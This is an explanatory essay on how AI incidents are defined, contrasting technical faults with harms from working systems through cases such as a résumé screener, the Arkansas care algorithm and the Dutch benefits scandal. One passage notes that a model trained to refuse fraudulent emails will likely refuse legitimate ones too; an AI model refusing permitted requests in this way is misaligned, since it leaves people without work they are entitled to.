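# AI incidents as unintended outcomes of use, not only technical failures

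## What a technical fault is and what is called an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in harm. For example, a face-recognition match might send police to the wrong door, or a customer might act on false advice from a chatbot. As late as 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still called it an "emerging term", as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). People define the term differently, and the definition affects what companies must report and which events get counted. Much of the disagreement is about whether the system must have malfunctioned for an event to count as an incident.

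Suppose an employer screens résumés with software that cannot read two-column layouts. The software turns those files into blank records, so the recruiter never sees the applicants who sent them. Now suppose instead that the software reads every file and runs as its makers planned, but ranks people by how few gaps they have in their employment history, because somebody used unbroken employment as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for ability. Parents who took leave and people who were ill end up at the bottom. A good applicant loses an interview in both cases, but only the first case involves a coding error that an engineer can fix.

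### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing have precise terms for describing the lost files. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error.

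In the screener, the fault is a few lines of code that assume a résumé has a single column of text. The code can go months without causing harm, and engineers call such a fault dormant. When somebody uploads a two-column résumé, the fault becomes active and produces an error, a blank record in the database. If the vacancy closes before anyone opens the list of applicants, the error goes no further, and many errors end that way. The failure comes when the recruiter opens the list and the applicant is not on it. Avižienis and colleagues would call this failure "unsignaled" because no warning appears. One system's failure acts as a fault in any system that depends on it, so the missing name becomes a fault in the employer's hiring process, which then fails by passing over someone the employer wanted.

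A system's function is what people intend it to do. Its specification is the written or implied statement of that intention, and is the standard for judging whether the system behaves correctly. A technical fault is a defect in software, hardware, data or a model that can make a system depart from its specification. For the file reader, a sufficient specification would be that every uploaded file yields a record with the applicant's name, jobs and dates, so a blank record violates it.

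The engineers' vocabulary may still cover the ranking by employment gaps, although the ranking violates no specification. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against the function itself, and the written description of the function may be wrong. When a service complies with its specification but is unacceptable to its users, Avižienis and colleagues call the defect a specification fault, which people may recognise only afterwards, by its consequences. They concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Their list of faults also includes deliberate bad decisions made without malice, such as a trade-off to save money or an operator's departure from procedure without considering the damage it might do.

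"Fault" in the 2004 taxonomy is much broader than "technical fault", and the decision to treat unbroken employment as a measure of ability could well qualify. Whether the screener *failed* is harder to say, because it depends on whose intention defines its function. If the employer wanted able staff, the specification described that wish badly and the service failed. If the employer wanted people without gaps, the screener did what it was meant to do and there was no service failure, although the same applicants lose out. What the rejected applicants wanted doesn't affect the result, because the taxonomy's "user" is whoever receives the service, here the recruiter. Applicants count mainly as part of the environment, which a safe system must not harm catastrophically.

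### What "it worked" can mean

When a company defends its software by saying that it worked, it may mean that the software matched its specification, reached its measured accuracy, or served the purpose for which people used it. Software can do one of these without doing the others, and this happens more often than the word "worked" suggests.

Suppose the screener's makers test it on 1,000 old applications, and it matches the recruiters' past decisions on 900 of them. They can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But suppose 100 of the applicants had career gaps, and the program got 60 of those wrong and only 40 of the other 900. Its error rate is then 60% for people with gaps and about 4% for everyone else, a difference the overall figure doesn't show. More seriously, the test measures only agreement with the recruiters' decisions. It doesn't measure how well anyone performed in the job, which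 is what the employer cared about.

AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020), a reference for IT managers, defines an output as something an activity delivers and an outcome as a result for a stakeholder that outputs make possible. The ranked list is an output, while who is hired or rejected is an outcome. Accuracy measures the quality of the output.

That leaves the specification, where a system trained on examples differs from ordinary software. A programmer who writes a file reader can state what it must do, and sometimes prove that it does. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) explains that modern programming languages let people encode a specification in the program's types and check it before release. But nobody writes the rule by which a trained model ranks résumés. Instead, developers fit a function *f*, from possible inputs *X* to outputs *Y*, to a set of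 examples, hoping that *f* agrees with the true function *g* that links the two. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the condition for perfect correctness as *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. However, *g* is usually unknown, since there would be little reason to train a model if somebody could write *g* down.

Nobody can therefore calculate exactly how often the model will err on new résumés, but theory can provide a bound. If the error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the model is called "probably approximately correct". In the invented test, 1,000 cases would put the true accuracy within roughly two percentage points of 90%, with the usual 95% confidence. But this holds only if future applicants resemble the old ones and the old decisions were right. It is doubtful that a single true function for ability exists. The examples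 end up serving as the specification, including whatever habits the recruiters had.

A wrong answer from a trained model does not look like a breakdown. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes a type of fixed model that is deterministic. If such a model scores a résumé wrongly, it gives that résumé the same wrong score every time, without a crash or an error message.

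"Working as designed" means meeting the specification, which may offer little reassurance for a trained model because in practice the specification can amount to just an accuracy target. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a lecture from Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, covers prediction accuracy first and then what correctness means when specifications are lacking. It describes the oracle problem, which is that a tester who does not know the right answer cannot tell a pass from a failure. Testers can partly get around this by checking invariants, properties that must hold whatever the right answer is. For example, changing the name on a résumé should not change its score. Invariants are useful, but they cover only what someone thought to check. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* describes the same limit in formal verification, which can cover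 only those characteristics of a learning system that humans can specify.

### Who notices, and who can put it right

Three roles recur in arguments over who should have prevented a harm. The developer, which European Union law calls the provider, builds, trains or supplies the system. The deployer puts the system to use in a real setting. The user works with it directly. In the invented case, a software firm is the developer, the employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the user. The applicant, who is harmed, has none of these roles. The roles can overlap. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count a person who intentionally uses a system in a real setting as one of its deployers.

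| | The screener loses files | The screener ranks by a poor proxy |
|---|---|---|
| How people notice | Uploads outnumber usable records, or an applicant complains | Somebody compares those who got through with those who could do the job |
| What repairs it | A patch, and a second look at the lost applications | A better measure of ability, or no ranking |
| Who can repair it | The developer's engineers | The employer, often with the developer's help |
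| Who answers for it | The developer to the employer, the employer to the applicants | Open to dispute: the employer that relied on the ranking, the developer that sold it, or both |

The cases in the right-hand column are hard to notice. An employer can count files and see how the people it hired turn out, but it never sees how the people it rejected would have done, so most of the evidence against the proxy does not exist. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which is not enough to reveal a pattern.

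Automated monitors miss many operational problems, even in services that engineers watch closely. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. They argue that when harm is spread thinly over many people, developers and deployers may detect nothing, and detection then depends on reports from those affected.

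### The older meaning of "incident"

People who run computer systems already use the word "incident" in a different sense. Their definition comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on managing IT services. In the *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011), an incident is an unplanned interruption to an IT service or a reduction in its quality. It can also be a component failure that has not yet affected anybody, such as the loss of one disk from a mirrored pair. In 2020, AXELOS kept the core of this definition but left out the disk example. ITIL Version 5 was announced in January 2026, and according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, the aim of incident management is still "restoring normal service operation as quickly as possible".

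The lost files fit this definition, but the proxy does not, because nothing stopped and quality did not drop. The ranking was just as poor on the day the screener went live, and restoring normal service would mean going back to ranking people by their career gaps. The neighbouring definition of "failure" does not cover the proxy either. In 2011 it covered the loss of ability to deliver a required output, and by 2020 it also covered a required "outcome", but a loss implies that the system once had the ability, and the screener never did.

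CWDS's *Incident Security and ITIL*, a California state government glossary page, gives a computer security definition of "incident" alongside the ITIL one. It defines an incident as an actual or threatened violation of security policy, or an occurrence that endangers information or the systems that hold it. The proxy would not count as an incident under this definition either.

*Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), the OECD's survey of other fields before it defined an AI incident, includes the EU's rules on medical devices. Under those rules, an incident can be a malfunction, a mistake in use due to the device's ergonomics, inadequate information from the manufacturer, or an undesirable side-effect. A device can therefore be involved in an incident without malfunctioning. This is probably the best precedent in the survey for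 counting the screener's proxy as an incident.

The editors of the AI Incident Database have moved further from the IT meaning. Atherton and McGregor exclude routine downtime unless it has significant consequences, so a chatbot outage that would fill an IT department's log for the day may not appear in the database. They also tell editors that calling a system "implicated" does not mean a technical defect has been proven. The two meanings overlap, but neither contains the other. The lost files are the more doubtful entry because, if the file reader is conventional code and the AI component played no part in losing the résumés, an editor might reasonably leave the case out.

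That database is one of three public collections that supply much of the evidence about AI incidents. It links press reports, court filings and other public documents to numbered incidents, and its editors record allegations without ruling on every fact. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers its cases from news reports around the world. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts submissions from the public and also lists events that could have caused harm.

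### What the definitions dispute

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether something must have broken. The IT reading requires a breakdown, or at least a decline in service. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does not require either. It uses an "effects-based" definition, which starts from what happened in the world.

 On that approach the ranking by career gaps counts as soon as it costs somebody an interview, whatever state the code is in.

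Definitions also differ on whether the harm must be unintended. If the employer had chosen the career-gap measure to keep parents out, the software, the ranking and the rejected applicants would be the same, but the harm would be deliberate. Some people would call this an AI incident, and others would call it discrimination by an employer, with the use of a computer being incidental.

Definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. An engineer might find the file bug the night before launch, or a recruiter might happen to look through the rejected applications and reinstate a good candidate. Some definitions count such near misses as incidents, while others class them as hazards, which are circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet done so.

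## Defining an incident by its harm, and whether the harm must be unintended

The best reason to define an incident by its harm is that people can often see the harm an AI system does long before anyone finds a fault in it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a case in Arkansas, where a home care programme for disabled people began using an algorithm to set each person's hours. Many lost hours although their health had not changed since the year before. Neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found an error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It mishandled major conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

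Under a definition that required a malfunction, nobody could have recorded an incident in Arkansas until the court case, however many people had gone without care. If the inspection had shown that the code matched its specification, and the specification simply allotted too few hours of care, the same definition would have excluded the case permanently, even though the same people would have lost the same hours.

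Outsiders rarely get to inspect the code. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the public documents behind the database's entries frequently leave out the technical facts. The companies involved know more, but they may not know enough, because customers can alter a system after they buy it and its logs may lack relevant information or be destroyed. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps in the evidence even where the law compels companies to report.

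Readers would also learn less from a register limited to malfunctions. Starbucks introduced software that allocated shifts based on forecasts of how busy each store would be. Hoffmann presents this as a case of software that functioned as intended, yet workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied so much that they could not count on a steady income. Another retailer considering such software could learn a good deal from this case, but a register of malfunctions would omit it.

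The model for this kind of learning is aviation, where investigators record human factors as well as technical ones. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, deaths per passenger mile in commercial flying have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The database's staff credit this partly to the industry's habit of examining its own accidents. Aircraft and training also improved over the same decades, so it is unclear from this figure how much that habit contributed.

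### The OECD's definition, phrase by phrase

The OECD defines an AI incident by the harm it causes. An incident is an event, a lasting circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" results, "directly or indirectly", in at least one of four kinds of harm. The definition comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). *Name it to tame it*, the OECD post that introduced it, includes the heading "AI incidents start with harm". Experts and policymakers had discussed the definition for more than 18 months because they wanted regulators in different countries to use the same terms with the same meaning. The OECD kept the definition for its common reporting framework in 2025, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

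The definition covers harm from an AI system's "development, use or malfunction", so ordinary use that leads to harm can be an incident even if nothing malfunctions. Development can be enough too. Perset and Aranda point out that a company that trains a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright before it has released anything. They also include harm from interactions between two or more AI systems, which could happen without any of them malfunctioning. "Use" includes uses outside a system's intended purpose and "intentional or unintentional misuse".

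The phrase "directly or indirectly" matters for software that only advises. The résumé screener ranks applicants by their career gaps, but a recruiter rejects them after reading the top of the list, so a definition limited to direct harm would probably miss the case. The phrase also makes it hard to decide which harms are too remote to count. An applicant who loses an interview because of the ranking may then fall behind on rent and lose a home, and these harms are indirect too. Perset and Aranda attach notes to most parts of the definition, but none of the notes limits how long the chain of effects may be.

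The four kinds of harm are broader than they first appear:

- **Health.** This means injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health.
- **Critical infrastructure.** The harm here is disruption of its management and operation. Some countries count financial and electoral systems as critical infrastructure.
- **Rights.** This covers violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Perset and Aranda place damage to a person's reputation here, as well as hate speech and disinformation.
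- **Property, communities and the environment.** Financial loss falls under property, and so does damage to an organisation's reputation.

There is no minimum severity. Perset and Aranda have separate terms, "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster", for the worst cases.

The third kind of harm depends partly on local law. In a country that forbids employers to penalise parental leave, the career-gap ranking may breach a protected right, and would then clearly be an incident. Elsewhere, someone would have to argue that losing an interview is a financial loss, which is harder when the interview might not have led to a job. The same software could cause an incident in one country and arguably none in another. The OECD seems to accept this, since it leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents to deal with. But observers who start from the outcome may still need legal advice to judge whether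 it counts as an incident.

### The AI Incident Database's tests

Sidhu and colleagues report that in 2021 Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, described an incident as a situation in which AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, harm in the real world. The database's current definition is "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The words "alleged" and "implicated" make it easier for a case to qualify, because editors can record an event before anybody has proved it, and an AI system can be implicated in a harm that it did not cause alone.

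The database's staff did not expect one sentence to settle hard cases. They adopted what they call "adaptive criteria", a set of rules that grows as new cases arrive. In the October 2026 edition of their guide, Atherton and McGregor condense the rules into five questions for editors:

1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
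3. Did the AI system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, that went beyond inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

An editor answers the third question with a but-for test, which lawyers use to decide whether one thing caused another. The editor imagines the same situation without the system's action, output, omission or authority to decide. If the harm would probably still have happened in much the same way, the system was not implicated. A system can be implicated without being the main cause.

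Suppose a nurse returns from parental leave and applies for a job, and the screener ranks the nurse last. If a newspaper reports the case and the employer confirms that it used the software, most of the five questions are easy to answer. The guide treats a consequential ranking of an identifiable person or group as enough to make an incident. The but-for test is harder to apply because the screener learned from earlier recruiters' decisions. If those recruiters also marked people down for career gaps, the nurse would probably have missed the interview anyway, and a strict test would clear the software because it had copied their prejudices. An editor could reply that a human reader might have made an exception for parental leave, whereas the software applied its rule to everyone, so the harm would not have happened in the same way. That is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about what a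 human reader would have done, and Paeth and colleagues accept that such questions may be impossible to answer.

Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should normally leave out: forecasts, thought experiments, general criticism of a product, model errors that never got beyond testing or a private draft, and demonstrations of a security flaw that harmed nobody. A story does not qualify merely because it involves an AI company. If thieves steal staff records from an AI project's poorly protected files, the case is out of scope because no AI system contributed to the theft. A documented harm can override these presumptions.

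Under these tests, a malfunction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an incident. The nurse's case can qualify even though the software did not malfunction, and a model that constantly produces nonsense does not qualify if nobody relies on its output.

AIAAIC's repository has a wider scope, covering "incidents and controversies" relating to AI, algorithms and automation, so it can include a scandal over quite simple software. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes an event that "potentially causes harm". The definition is narrower in other respects, because the event must be sudden, become public, and amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The career-gap ranking was not sudden, since it had worked the same way from the day the employer installed it. It would probably have to enter the repository as a controversy.

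### Four events under two definitions

The OECD's definition and the AI Incident Database's tests give the same result in many cases, but they differ on three of the four invented events below.

| Event | OECD definition | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A swindler imitates a woman's voice with a cloning tool, and her father sends his savings | Incident | Incident |
| A translation app tells a diner with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, and a waiter who happens to overhear takes the plate away | Hazard | Incident, as a near harm |
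| A studio trains an image model on an illustrator's drawings without permission, and never releases it | Incident, if the training broke copyright law | Probably out of scope |
| Researchers find that a screener ranks people with career gaps lower at forty employers, but can't identify any employer or applicant | Incident, if the ranking broke the law | Issue, until someone identifies actual cases |

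The OECD disagrees with Atherton and McGregor about the diner's case because it classes near misses as hazards, not incidents. It counts the illustrator's case as an incident because its definition covers harm from an AI system's "development", and building the model led to the breach. Atherton and McGregor require the AI system itself to have helped produce the harm, and the model did nothing to the illustrator. A person copied the drawings, and copying them for some other purpose would have done the same harm.

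The forty employers are the most troubling case for the AI Incident Database. Its editors want an event with a place, a date and a victim. They file a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", their term for a potential harm or general concern. But rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected, so discrimination by software may well first show up in statistics. The database has not always been so strict. Paeth and colleagues wrote that it chose to include harms to society as a whole, citing a report that YouTube recommended more election-fraud videos to the users who most doubted the result, though it was unclear whether any single viewer had been harmed. The current guide seems to leave less room for such entries, although a deployment of limited scope can still qualify if its decisions can be traced.

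The translation app made a mistake. In the other three events, the software may have worked as its makers planned, but whether it did does not change the entries in either column of the table.

### Unintended by whom

The swindler meant to take the money, yet the event is an incident under both definitions. Perset and Aranda explicitly list intentional misuse, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". Describing AI incidents as *unintended* outcomes of use therefore adds a condition that neither definition contains. It may be a good condition, but it is hard to apply without knowing whose intention matters and what they must not have intended.

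The company that made the voice-cloning tool presumably did not want anyone to rob the father, so his loss was unintended if the developer's intention decides the matter, but deliberate if the user's does. Judged by the developer's intention, most fraud that people commit with commercial software is also unintended. Where the deployer is a separate organisation, its intentions may differ from those of both the developer and the user.

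Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), deals with this by asking which party meant to do harm. Hoffmann calls the result harm by design when a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, and misuse when only the user has bad intentions. The distinction is sensible, but outsiders often can't apply it. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann found 48 in which it was impossible to tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to do harm.

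"Unintended" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the use or the harm. The employer in the screener case intended to rank applicants, and may have chosen to rank them by career gaps, but it did not intend to shut out parents. The case therefore qualifies only if "unintended" describes the harm. If the word described the use, hardly any case would qualify, because organisations seldom deploy software by accident. The OECD's phrase "intentional or unintentional misuse" describes the use. A student who gets a chatbot to do an assignment knows that this is against the rules, but does not set out to learn less. This is intentional misuse with an unintended harm, and Hoffmann, who uses the same example, distinguishes it from malicious misuse.

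"Unintended" therefore makes most sense if it describes a harm that no one who built, deployed or used the system meant to cause. The nurse's lost interview is unintended in this sense, but the father's lost savings are not.

### Why it helps to keep accidents apart from malice

The reason for separating the nurse from the father is mainly practical, since what would help one would do little for the other. A developer can try to stop swindlers by restricting who may use the tool or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Hoffmann points out that a model that refuses to write fraudulent emails will probably refuse some legitimate ones too, because it can't detect the intent behind a request. Neither measure would have helped the Starbucks workers, who needed someone to consider how the schedules would affect staff before the company adopted the software, perhaps by asking them.

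Counting deliberate and unintended harms together also makes totals hard to interpret. If voice-cloning fraud doubles in a year, the number of AI incidents rises, and a reader who sees only the total might conclude that hospitals and employers have become more careless with AI.

However, a record of incidents can include both accidents and malicious acts and still distinguish between them. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, covers entity (whether a person or an AI system caused the harm), intentionality (whether it was deliberate) and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment). The taxonomy was designed for risks, but Sidhu and colleagues note that MIT's AI Incident Tracker now uses it to sort incidents too. The tracker's users can look up intent, but intent does not determine whether an event is an incident. Atherton and McGregor similarly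 offer misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at a case.

It is probably better to include incidents whether or not the harm was intended, because evidence of intent tends to emerge late, if at all. Editors who included only unintended harm would have to delete the career-gap case if an email later showed that a manager had wanted to keep parents out, even though that evidence would make the case more interesting.

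Intent is also a matter of degree. Hoffmann sorts the ways AI causes harm into intentional and unintentional mechanisms, but concedes that real cases fall on a spectrum from unforeseeable consequences to malice. In between, a company may negligently fail to consider who could get hurt, or recklessly ignore an obvious danger. Classifying such a case properly requires knowing how the company reached its decision, and companies generally don't publish that. Hoffmann therefore presumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

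An outside researcher can hardly avoid this presumption, but it benefits companies that put little in writing. It probably does not explain Hoffmann's finding that most of the sampled incidents were unintentional, because errors and malfunctions made up the largest group. The presumption matters more when a working system harms people and the question is whether its owners wanted the harm or merely accepted it.

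### Harm that people foresee but do not intend

Sociologists have argued about a related problem for decades. In a 1936 article on the "unanticipated" consequences of purposeful action, Robert Merton named three reasons people fail to foresee what their actions will do. They may lack knowledge, or they may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may also want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any others, which Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest".

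Later writers mostly replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended". Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that this change was harmful. An effect can be anticipated but unintended, such as the drowsiness a doctor expects when prescribing a strong painkiller. Such effects are hard to classify once people use "unintended" to mean "unforeseen". Parvin and Pollock think this confusion benefits technology companies and their admirers, because they can disown harms they could easily have predicted.

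Parvin and Pollock illustrate the point with a conversation over coffee. An enthusiast for "smart cities" praises a central traffic system that could clear the road for ambulances. A colleague raises the risks of mass surveillance and hacking, and wonders what use it is to reach the hospital sooner if patients then wait for hours. The enthusiast ends the discussion by answering, "There are always unintended consequences." But the colleague had just predicted the consequences, so they can't have been unforeseeable. Parvin and Pollock call this an "angel trick". Like an angel who only carries out God's orders, the speaker claims responsibility for a small area, here traffic, and none for what happens outside it.

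The Starbucks case shows why this matters for AI incidents. Hoffmann thinks the company is unlikely to have adopted the software to cause its workers hardship, and that is surely right. But software that fits shifts to predicted customer demand will give people irregular hours when demand is irregular, and a manager could have worked that out beforehand. Merton's third obstacle, a preoccupation with the result one wants, is at least as plausible an explanation as ignorance. Classifying the harm only as "unintended" leaves out what the workers would most like to know, which is why the company didn't prevent a harm it could have foreseen.

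Parvin and Pollock themselves acknowledge that calling a harm unintended lets critics expose it and press for a correction without having to blame anyone, which can be difficult or politically damaging. This is a considerable advantage for people who collect incident reports, because a hospital employee may be willing to report that a system harmed a patient but unwilling to accuse the head of department of recklessness. The conversation in Parvin and Pollock's essay is a composite of their own encounters. It shows convincingly how calling a harm unintended can shut down an argument, but not how often companies use the word that way.

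But almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against hindsight bias and tell them to keep track of what people knew at each stage. An incident record can do this by giving the date of the first complaint, or noting that staff had warned of the problem before launch. Readers can then judge whether the company should have known. The word "unintended" adds little to such a record. Parvin and Pollock's criticism therefore weakens the case for requiring harm to be unintended, but it does not count against defining incidents by their harm.

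### Whether such a definition admits everything

If an incident requires neither faulty software nor accidental harm, it is unclear what the definition excludes, since many organisations now use AI somewhere and things go wrong in all of them.

Atherton and McGregor distinguish harm from "ordinary friction", such as a user's annoyance or a chatbot's failure to answer a question. The harm can be minor, and an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify. Editors look for a documented consequence that "matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction". A court case invented by a chatbot is normally a product error if a lawyer spots it in a private draft, but it is an incident if the lawyer files the document with a court. Even thousands of complaints about an outage do not establish harm by themselves.

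The OECD's definition has no comparable filter. It counts financial loss of any size and sets no limit on how indirect the cause of a harm can be, so a chatbot outage that loses a shop owner a morning's orders is literally an AI incident. National authorities may narrow the definition as they see fit, and they would have to. The criticism that everything counts as an incident is therefore fairer when applied to the OECD's wording than to the database's practice.

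Even there, the line depends on editors' judgement, and judgements of harm vary. Researchers at CSET wrote a scheme for recording harm in the database's cases, and refined its definitions, examples and procedures several times so that people would classify cases consistently. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because the people classifying cases drew on their own cultural and personal experience. Intangible harms were particularly difficult because it can be impossible to know whether they happened or only could have. Defining incidents by harm therefore removes the need to inspect the code, but requires people to agree on what counts as harm.

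They also have to decide how many incidents there were. In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues still listed this among the field's open problems, asking when a single incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when it is spread over many people or deployments.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how hard it can be to decide where one incident begins and ends. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody is sure when the algorithmic parts of the process came into use, so the start of the incident is uncertain. Its end is also unclear, because the accusations put families under severe financial strain and many children went into foster care. The whole affair could count as one incident, or each family's case could count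 separately. Incidents involving popular chatbots are also hard to count. These chatbots have millions of users, so even a rare kind of false answer can affect thousands of people, each with a separate and nearly identical complaint.

The database's editors partly solve the problem by recording some repeats as "variants", which are distinct events that involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. Editors may also keep one entry for a disinformation campaign and another for a single forged video within it, if both are useful to researchers. These rules are sensible for an archive, but they don't determine how many incidents to count. Suppose journalists name the forty employers that used the career-gap screener, along with 3,000 applicants who lost interviews. An editor could defend one entry or forty, and a victim could argue for 3,000.

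Incidents are easier to count when they are defined by technical fault, at least when the fault is an ordinary bug. One release introduces the bug and a later one fixes it, and it is one bug however many people it affects. Harm has no such natural unit, so Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as a safety rate unless they can also say how much people used the systems and which cases the database is likely to have missed.

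## Defining an incident as a failure of judgement, oversight or governance

A definition based on harm identifies which events to record but does not explain why the harm happened. One common answer is that people are usually the cause, because somebody trusted a system unwisely, a check on it did not work, or an organisation used it where it should not have. *Responsible AI is now a governance risk, not an ethics debate*, a Monash Lens article from Monash University, is a typical statement of this view. It has the heading "When AI systems fail, governance usually fails first", and lists common gaps such as systems with no clear owner. Governance here means an organisation's arrangements for deciding who may use a system, for what purpose, and who must act when something goes wrong. The article gives examples but no counts, so its claim that governance "usually" fails first is an impression.

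If taken as a definition, this view would make an AI incident a harm that results from a failure of judgement, oversight or governance, whether or not the software was faulty.

### Accidents in which every part works

This view comes from research on industrial disasters, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance.) In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that failure is a "normal" behaviour of complex systems, one that their design makes possible even if nobody foresaw it. Engineers often estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the probabilities that individual parts will fail. If each of two safeguards fails on one day in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will be down on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if they share a power supply, that estimate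 is wrong, because one outage can disable both. The calculation also leaves out accidents in which every part works as designed but the combination causes harm.

The psychologist James Reason studied how organisations create the conditions for accidents long before they happen. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug commits what Reason called an active failure. Understaffing on the ward is a latent condition, an example from RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page on medical error. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up to leave a clear path through. Kroll and colleagues think this model is out of date because it treats failures as random. When a hospital cuts staff, both the nurse and the pharmacist who is supposed to catch the nurse's mistakes become more likely to make errors, so the holes tend to line up.

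Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal had failed in the cold, and a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. Vaughan attributed the loss to the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing visibly bad happens as a result. Similarly, a recruiter might notice odd rankings in the first week, hear no complaints, and stop noticing them by the third month.

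The engineer Nancy Leveson argues against equating accidents with breakdowns. She treats safety as a matter of control, in which people, software and rules together keep a system out of dangerous states. An accident can therefore happen without any component failing, because nobody imposed the limit that would have prevented it. Reliability doesn't help much here, since a reliable component may do the wrong thing every time. Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from "requirements flaws, not coding errors". Most of that software was presumably written by hand, so the claim may not apply to trained models, which can err even when somebody has stated the requirement correctly.

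Kroll and colleagues give an example involving a trained model, which American healthcare providers used to allocate care to high-risk patients. The model used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but did not see that the proxy would introduce it.

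### From safety engineering to AI

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Leveson to explain what controlling an AI system would require. The controller may be a person, a program or both, and must meet four conditions:

1. It has a goal, including limits that it must not cross.
2. It can act on whatever it is supposed to control.
3. It gets feedback about what is happening.
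4. It has a model of the process, meaning a sufficiently accurate idea of how its actions will affect things.

Accidents often happen because the model in the fourth condition does not match reality. Dobbe applies the list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which affected more than 26,000 families. Officials had plenty of power to act, but they relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not consider what a false accusation would do to a household. If they had, they could have set a limit in advance, such as requiring a proper way for families to contest an accusation before it ruined them.

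Testing a model on its own may not be enough, because it would not detect bias that comes from how people use the model. Engineers can adjust a crime-prediction model until it passes a fairness test. If officers then use its predictions to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, those arrests become data for the next version and the bias returns.

In 2016 a Tesla using its Autopilot feature hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing" its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. As Dobbe presents the findings, the car did roughly what its makers had built it to do, but it lacked an effective limit on where and how people could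 use it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to the most advanced AI models. It argues that hazards can come from interactions in the system around a model, and that analysing the system's components separately will miss these hazards.

### A car standard for hazards without malfunctions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already has separate standards for these two sources of danger in cars. The ISO 26262 series covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It assumes that what the car is meant to do is safe, and considers how the car might fail to do it. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers cars that can still behave dangerously without such faults. For example, a car may misperceive its surroundings or do something its driver does not expect. ISO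 notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

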